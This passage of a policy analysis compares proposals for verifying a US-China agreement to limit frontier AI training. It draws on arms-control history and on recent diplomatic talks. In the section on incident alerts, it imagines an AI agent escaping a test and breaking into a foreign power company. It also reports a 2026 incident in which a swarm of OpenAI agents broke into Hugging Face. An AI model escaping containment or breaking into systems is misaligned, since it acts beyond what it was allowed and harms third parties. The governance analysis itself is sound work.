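Two published proposals combine these methods into a full agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would join. The stricter one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out a halt that could last for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence with current techniques would probably cause human extinction.

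The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3. A state must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts and supply all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The inspectors may not take data away, but an international technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s may operate only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the speed assumed earlier, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

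The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better training methods would otherwise let developers build more capable AI within the FLOP limit. Larger permitted runs may use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors find an unfamiliar method, that is evidence of forbidden research. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would help to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

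The provisions for challenge inspections look weaker. They follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council votes to stop it, but the draft requires an Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so that article, read by itself, would let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to continue their own intelligence work, which would preserve some of the search for undeclared sites but would not get inspectors into a site that a country refused to open.

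They answer several other objections themselves. One is that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments, to which they reply that superintelligence built by a private company could give a handful of people far more power. Another is that keeping existing chips would allow a fast breakout, while destroying them might force a cheat to spend a decade rebuilding. They accept this risk to preserve safe uses of AI, and rely on inspectors to notice a breakout and on governments to stop it. They concede that their plan depends on frontier AI still needing a lot of computation. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of Anthropic's recent gains, which makes that dependence more worrying than it looked in 2025.

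The other proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Before the pause, they jointly raise a limit on AI capability.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the inspections would work. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and send auditors to the factories. They trace existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that the other side can audit. Equipment there shows both governments what the chips are doing. Alexander says this equipment would take one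 or two years to develop, while Harack and colleagues estimate five years of serious effort.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A halt until superintelligence is safe to build | Joint progress at a controlled speed, then a five-year pause |
| What states declare | AI chips, and each training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts | All their compute |
| What inspectors check | Chip production, monitored facilities, permitted runs and researchers' work | Chip factories, licensed data centres and the work done there |
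| What becomes visible | Code, data and models, to inspectors and the two leading governments | Research, to the public as well as governments |
| What may stay hidden | Groups of up to 16 H100 equivalents, and any chips that the search misses | About 1.5% of existing chips |

Plan A assumes that inspection will be incomplete. It estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and it assumes that a cheat would use the rest for the most dangerous project it could. For a state with 400,000 chips, 1.5% is 6,000, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in five days and 10²⁶ in about 16 months. A state could therefore easily exceed MIRI's limit with hidden chips. Alexander reports that the plan's designers estimate such a project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the monitored programmes would have so much more compute. This is one reason they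 want the deal to achieve its purpose within a limited time.

Gan's catch-up times assume that the follower cheats with its whole programme, so they are too short for a hidden project confined to 1.5% of the follower's chips. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the project would do its own research at about 12% of the normal speed. Under the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up would then take about 26 months, if the project still absorbed the leader's ideas at the same rate. Plan A may make that easy, since it requires researchers to publish their ideas.

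This openness is the biggest difference between the two designs. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* favours it as a way to "learn what's scary and stop doing that". In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, a critic argued that if someone publicly discovered a much more efficient method, limits on data centres could become worthless. The critic wanted research kept secret instead, with American and Chinese officials overseeing it in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret projects. One of Plan A's designers added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

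Secrecy would keep a dangerous method away from small groups and third countries, while openness would show the two governments, and everyone else, what kind of breakout had become possible. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic improvement and get more of its progress from additional chips, which inspectors can count. But Gan's model suggests that adding chips shortens the response window if the two countries later pause.

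Privacy is another common objection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, warns that taps on data centres would let governments read almost everything people ask AI to do. Plan A would allow AI services that keep no record of users' requests, but it would limit those with strict guarantees to 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide. Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, responds to fears of surveillance by stressing that the plan regulates specialised chips, not phones or home computers. That does not answer the critique, because people would use those devices to send requests to monitored data centres. A member of the Plan A team gave a better answer, saying that the plan would still work with much more private use. The team also argued that other likely futures would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies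 and countries would control frontier AI and the public would know less about it.

### Fears that inspectors cannot settle

A successful inspection shows what a state has done, but governments also worry about what it will do next. If Plan A's pause is due to end in 2040, both countries may spend 2039 building data centres. Inspectors can confirm that the new chips are serving customers, but they can't tell whether the government intends to switch them all to training the day the pause ends. MIRI's halt has no fixed end date, although either government could still change its mind.

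Inspectors cannot feasibly cover some activities. Harack and colleagues warn that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, would face severe political obstacles. A rival that mainly feared AI-guided drones would learn little from a report that found no violations at data centres.

Progress within the rules can be as alarming as cheating. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Everyone can see the research, and no rule yet forbids it. Chinese regulators think it is acceptable, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

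*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* treats this episode as evidence that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disputes. Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's compute but would lose its own as a result, so a failed negotiation could do great damage. It adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear signal, since radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI development is dangerous. The Plan A team replied that governments handling such disputes case by case, with good information about each other's research, would still be better off than they are now, and invited proposals for a better procedure. Inspectors could supply that information in the Chinese case, but they would have no violation to report, and the two governments would still have to decide whether the research should continue.

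## What governments have accepted and what they would refuse

Inspectors can work only where a government lets them in, and governments have usually refused. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. A state that limits its arms has to reveal enough for its rival to catch cheating, but the same information may help the rival attack or out-build it. They consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control.

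In their model, an agreement must allow enough access that a cheat would expect to be caught, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Gan's example gives numbers for both requirements. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, and each country scores 2.5 if both hold back. The other figures in this table are invented.

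| Access to data centres | Chance of catching a cheat in time | Inspecting state's score if it breaks the agreement and uses what it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and trade records only | 15% | 1.2 | Fails, because cheating pays |
| Chip counts and cameras | 40% | 1.9 | Can last |
| Full records of every job | 75% | 2.8 | Fails, because the inspecting state gains by breaking it |

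If the same buildings also held military secrets, a chip count might be worth 2.6 to the inspecting state instead of 1.9, and then none of the three levels of access would work.

Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond. Gan is less hopeful because monitoring in Gan's model becomes more expensive as the time available to respond shrinks, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that it costs almost nothing compared with an arms race.

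Historical cases show how easily a rival can misread a refusal. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refused to open a data centre used by its intelligence services could easily face the same suspicion.

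States also hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its forces partly because some of its military stocks had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty feared that France would learn how little a British promise of protection was worth. This complicates transparency meant to reassure, since a fact that calms a rival may alarm an ally or invite pressure from someone else. The naval treaties of the period avoided the problem because governments could rely on spies and newspapers to count battleships, which took years to build, mostly in the open.

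### Why data centres are hard to open

The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely they are used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

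| | Few other uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to checking | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The computations in a data centre seem to belong there, because a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one and the same chips may serve hospitals, banks and spies. The chips are easier to find and count, so governments that would refuse to let inspectors see what the chips are doing may accept a rule about where they are.

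Daley places frontier compute between missile silos and biotechnology for similar reasons. An inspector checking the size of one run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. AI makes such leaks worse because a rival can store harmless-looking records and analyse them years later with better systems. Daley therefore wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined government.

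Keeping secrets away from the inspected equipment would also help. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to military bases. An AI agreement could similarly open commercial data centres to inspectors and exempt a few military ones, up to a fixed number of chips. The exemption would make the agreement easier to sign, but the exempt centres would be an obvious place to cheat, so that number would have to be small.

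### Three inspections a year, or seven

Governments repeatedly refused inspection during the Cold War. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviets rejected it as spying. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA estimate that the United States would gain more general information from mutual inspection than the Soviet Union would, because Soviet society was so closed. But the Soviets accepted inspection in Antarctica in 1959, where they had few military secrets to protect, so they do not seem to have opposed inspection on principle.

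The two sides came closer in talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. At the end of 1962, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that the United States had cut its request from 12 to 20 visits a year down to eight to ten. He had hoped the Soviets would raise their offer of two or three in return, and admitted that he did not fully understand why inspection caused Khrushchev such difficulty. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, Washington eventually came down to seven, but Moscow would not go above three.

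They had also misunderstood each other's offers. Kennedy insisted in his letter that his ambassador had never mentioned fewer than eight inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows that in April 1963 the State Department told its embassy to deny, if asked, that Washington had ever meant to suggest it would accept two to four. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where no inspectors were needed, but did not ban underground tests.

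To illustrate what the four extra visits might have added, suppose 50 tremors a year were suspicious and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose three sites at random would have a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site, and with seven visits the chance would be 55%. The calculation does not show which chance is good enough, and American officials disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

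Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why such disputes last. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was a real method, but how useful it would be depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Anyone who wanted to block the treaty could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with training runs spread across many small sites.

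### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

Some Cold War agreements avoided the problem by limiting only what satellites could see. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 because neither side really wanted the inspections it would have needed. By 1972, American satellites could reliably count missile launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators of that year's SALT I agreement limited launchers.

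The Soviet position on inspectors changed in the summer of 1986, while thirty-five states were meeting in Stockholm for talks on making military exercises in Europe less alarming. Coe and Vaynman describe an August Politburo meeting where Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation on European security, argued that inspections would teach Moscow useful things about American forces. Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame", but the political leaders outvoted him.

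In the Stockholm agreement that September, the states promised to announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead. Each also had to admit up to three inspections a year, with no right to refuse them. Khrushchev had offered the same number in 1963, but the Stockholm inspectors checked whether troop movements matched what a government had announced, rather than whether it was obeying a ban or a cap on forces. The Soviet Union therefore first opened its territory to inspections it could not refuse for reassurance.

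The INF Treaty of December 1987 went much further and eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could not verify this because the missiles' mobile launchers were easy to hide. In the early 1980s the United States had demanded inspections at any time and place. As agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights at American factories working on stealth aircraft and radar. Officials mocked the demand as the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it could have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

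The negotiators settled on much narrower access. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory exit that measured the second stage through the closed container. Inspectors could tell whether a banned missile was leaving but learned little else. Even so, the Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

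Better equipment was only part of the change. Soviet divisions were as disorganised in 1986 as before, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government had decided that exposing this would embarrass the generals more than it would endanger the country. Gorbachev could also use inspections to oversee his own military. Wheeler, Baker and Considine saw accepting inspectors as an act of trust, while Coe and Vaynman think both sides had concluded that the risk was small. The two explanations are compatible, since Gorbachev's view of American intentions could have affected how risky he thought inspections were.

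*Enemies in Agreement* (2026), New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's recent book, adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise fits this claim, which suggests that a proposal that fails this year may succeed under the next government without new technology.

### Do more dangerous weapons get stricter checks?

If governments matched verification to danger, the most powerful AI systems might eventually receive the closest inspection. Wan, Miars and colleagues tested this idea on 31 arms control agreements in *Trust but Quantify*, a study from Uppsala University. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on the number of verification methods, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections happened automatically, the use of national technical means and how much of a weapon's life the checks covered.

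Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but the exceptions are striking.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |

The Biological Weapons Convention scored half as much as the 1992 Open Skies treaty, which grew out of Eisenhower's plan, even though biological weapons are far more dangerous than unarmed observation flights. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other, while agreements among many countries tended to have weaker ones. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties more readily than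 deep access to systems and training data.

The scores are a rough guide. The researchers produced the study in a two-day sprint and chose the weights themselves, weighting depth of access and number of methods most heavily. A list of completed agreements also leaves out proposals that failed because negotiators couldn't agree on inspection, such as the full test ban sought in 1963. The list may therefore overstate how far danger leads governments to accept strict verification.

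### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither has agreed to declare its chips or training runs.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls the results modest. The main one came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart them.

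On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how it would work. Xi visited Washington later that week. China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced in *Urgent* (2026) that the two countries would establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel in their own statements, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

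Two months later, no public statement had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports just before the meeting. On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

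American companies have gone further at home. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The companies made these voluntary commitments to their own government, so China gains no right to see the auditors' findings. The audits could still help an international agreement, because a government can declare its companies' activities more accurately if independent auditors have checked them.

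### Why an alert is not a disclosure of strength

An incident alert corrects a mistaken belief about one event. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think that Washington had ordered an attack. Washington could quickly tell Beijing that the agent had escaped, which addresses it was using and how to block it. Beijing would not need to know how many chips were used to train the agent or how well it scored on tests. Like the launch notices of 1988, such a message would reveal almost nothing about the sender's strength.

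The separation is imperfect. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A full account of such an incident would show rivals what the agents could do and, judging by Ding's model, might lead some of them to speed up. An alert should therefore give the recipient what it needs to limit the damage, but leave out the AI model's other abilities and how its developer trained it.

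An alert also reveals little about the programme behind it. A government could report every accident promptly while hiding a million chips. If no alerts arrive, there may have been no accidents, or nobody may have reported them. Even a sincere warning may fail to get through. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

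The United States and China may each lack a suitable official to take calls from the other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* argues that in both countries, the officials who understand frontier models are not the ones with authority to act. The American government's main testing centre, CAISI, depends on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a model's release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. This would be an even bigger problem for compute declarations, because the office that received them would have to judge whether they were true.

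### What each government fears it would lose

Chinese experts often start from the view that cooperation is possible without much trust. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel requires only that both sides recognise their shared vulnerabilities. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes starting with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis system later. Xiao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Sun, asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before talks. The American chip restrictions came less than three months later, just before the Shenzhen summit. But Xiao also criticises Beijing for requesting substantive technical talks without publishing an agenda or specific aims.

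Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up. In nuclear diplomacy, Chinese officials have long argued that openness about numbers favours the stronger side. A small nuclear force survives partly because its enemy is unsure of its size and location. China has therefore been readier to explain its intentions, such as its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, than to publish the size of its arsenal. If Beijing reasoned the same way about AI, it would be readier to discuss its safety policy than to list its data centres. A list would also reveal restricted American chips, and Washington could use that information to close the routes that supply them.

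China is also suspicious of monitoring equipment that Americans design. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chips that report their location would make inspections easier, but a Chinese official could reasonably worry that they might also report other information or let Washington switch them off. Xiao describes a similar dispute over software, in which a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

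American objections concern theft as well as cheating. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. An American company that believes the accusation would see giving Chinese inspectors its training records as helping to complete the theft. The United States also has more unreleased capability to lose, if its companies' internal models are as far ahead as their employees say.

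The US government also doubts that talks on AI safety will stay limited to safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a slowdown but thinks a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States. Officials who share that fear will resist any disclosure that helps China catch up, even if it makes both countries' AI safer. There is a precedent with biological weapons. A history cited by Coe and Vaynman found that in the 1990s the United States passed up routine inspection of Russian laboratories mainly to protect its own biodefence work, even after learning of the huge Soviet weapons programme.

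### Build trust, build inspections, or exchange warnings first

The most common advice is to start small and let trust grow. MacCarthy and Schonander propose in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that experts from both governments share ways of testing models and reducing their risks, without either side making its conduct depend on the other's. They would postpone discussing red lines and release restrictions until the two governments had restored some minimum trust, and would keep export controls out of the talks. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, proposes "selective sharing" about incidents, beginning with public information, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

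This approach requires little of either government, so it could start at once. But sharing test methods would not correct an exaggerated estimate of a rival's chips or reveal a secret training run. Unchecked declarations might not build much trust either, as the biological weapons reports showed. The main benefit would be helping officials and scientists get to know each other and learn to use the same terms before a crisis.

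The opposite advice is to build verification first, because the two governments don't trust each other. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports this, since it holds that an agreement can work even between states with hostile aims if monitoring can expose cheating quickly enough. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants more than an exchange of ideas. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

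Harack and colleagues estimate that complete verification could be five years away, and the pause may be needed sooner. The two governments can at least test equipment together before they agree on what to limit. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that developed and tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban. Its work took two decades, so Daley recommends much shorter cycles for AI, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

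Daley's own proposal falls between these two approaches. Each side would warn the other of large training runs, but neither would accept a cap. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare limited reports from those records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach and how to respond.

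A leading government that expects a lasting advantage would refuse this bargain. It makes sense for other governments only if being surprised, and having to mobilise in an emergency, would harm them more than hiding their training runs would help them.

Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, and the remaining uncertainty leads its rival to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Publishing honest estimates of how much each method can detect, and how much information it leaks, might slow this cycle, though Daley does not expect it to end.

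The Stockholm agreement is the best precedent for Daley's sequence. Governments exchanged notices and let inspectors check them, and the INF Treaty followed 15 months later. This shows that governments can accept inspection of a warning system before they accept inspection of a ban. But one success does not prove that the first agreement caused the second, since Gorbachev wanted both.

The most promising order for AI is therefore to start now with incident alerts and joint tests of equipment, then add compute totals, and then add notices of training runs that inspectors can check. A cap could come last if there were time. If a dangerous system seemed only months away, the two governments might have to agree on a cap with crude checks, such as counting chips and leaving some visibly idle.

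### What a leader and a follower might accept

The ranking below is a judgement based on these cases and on the assumption that the leader has better models, more chips and the companies that design the chips, while the follower is trying to catch up. For each of them, rank 1 is the measure it would accept most readily.

| Measure | Leader | Follower | Main reason for the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
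| Incident alerts | 1 | 1 | They can prevent a crisis and reveal little |
| Location reporting in exported chips | 2 | 9 | The follower bears nearly all the intrusion |
| Joint tests of verification equipment | 3 | 3 | They need no access to real data centres |
| Sharing methods for safety testing | 4 | 2 | The follower probably learns more |
| Rounded national compute totals | 5 | 6 | They may expose weakness or smuggled chips |
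| Inspectors counting chips at declared sites | 6 | 7 | Site lists can help spies and military planners |
| Notices of large training runs | 7 | 4 | The leader gives more warning than it receives |
| Checks on what chips are computing | 8 | 8 | They threaten both military and commercial secrets |
| Results for unreleased models | 9 | 5 | They show the follower how far it has to go |

Incident alerts are the only measure here that both governments have accepted in principle. They disagree most over location reporting. A leader could narrow the disagreement by putting the same equipment in its own data centres and letting the follower's engineers examine the design, as American experts explained their X-ray device to the Soviets. The follower might still prefer equipment the two countries built together.

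Some measures would be easier to accept as a package, because each side would get the information it most wants in exchange for disclosing something it would rather keep secret. The leader cares more about finding hidden chips, while the follower worries more about being surprised by a new model. So the leader could notify the follower of its training runs in return for chip counts at the follower's sites.

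The ranks would change if the two countries swapped places or drew level. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that by October 2026 the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. That comparison leaves out unreleased models, so neither government can be sure how large the gap is. This uncertainty could help negotiators, because a government that does not know whether it will be leading in two years has reason to want notice rules it could accept whether ahead or behind.
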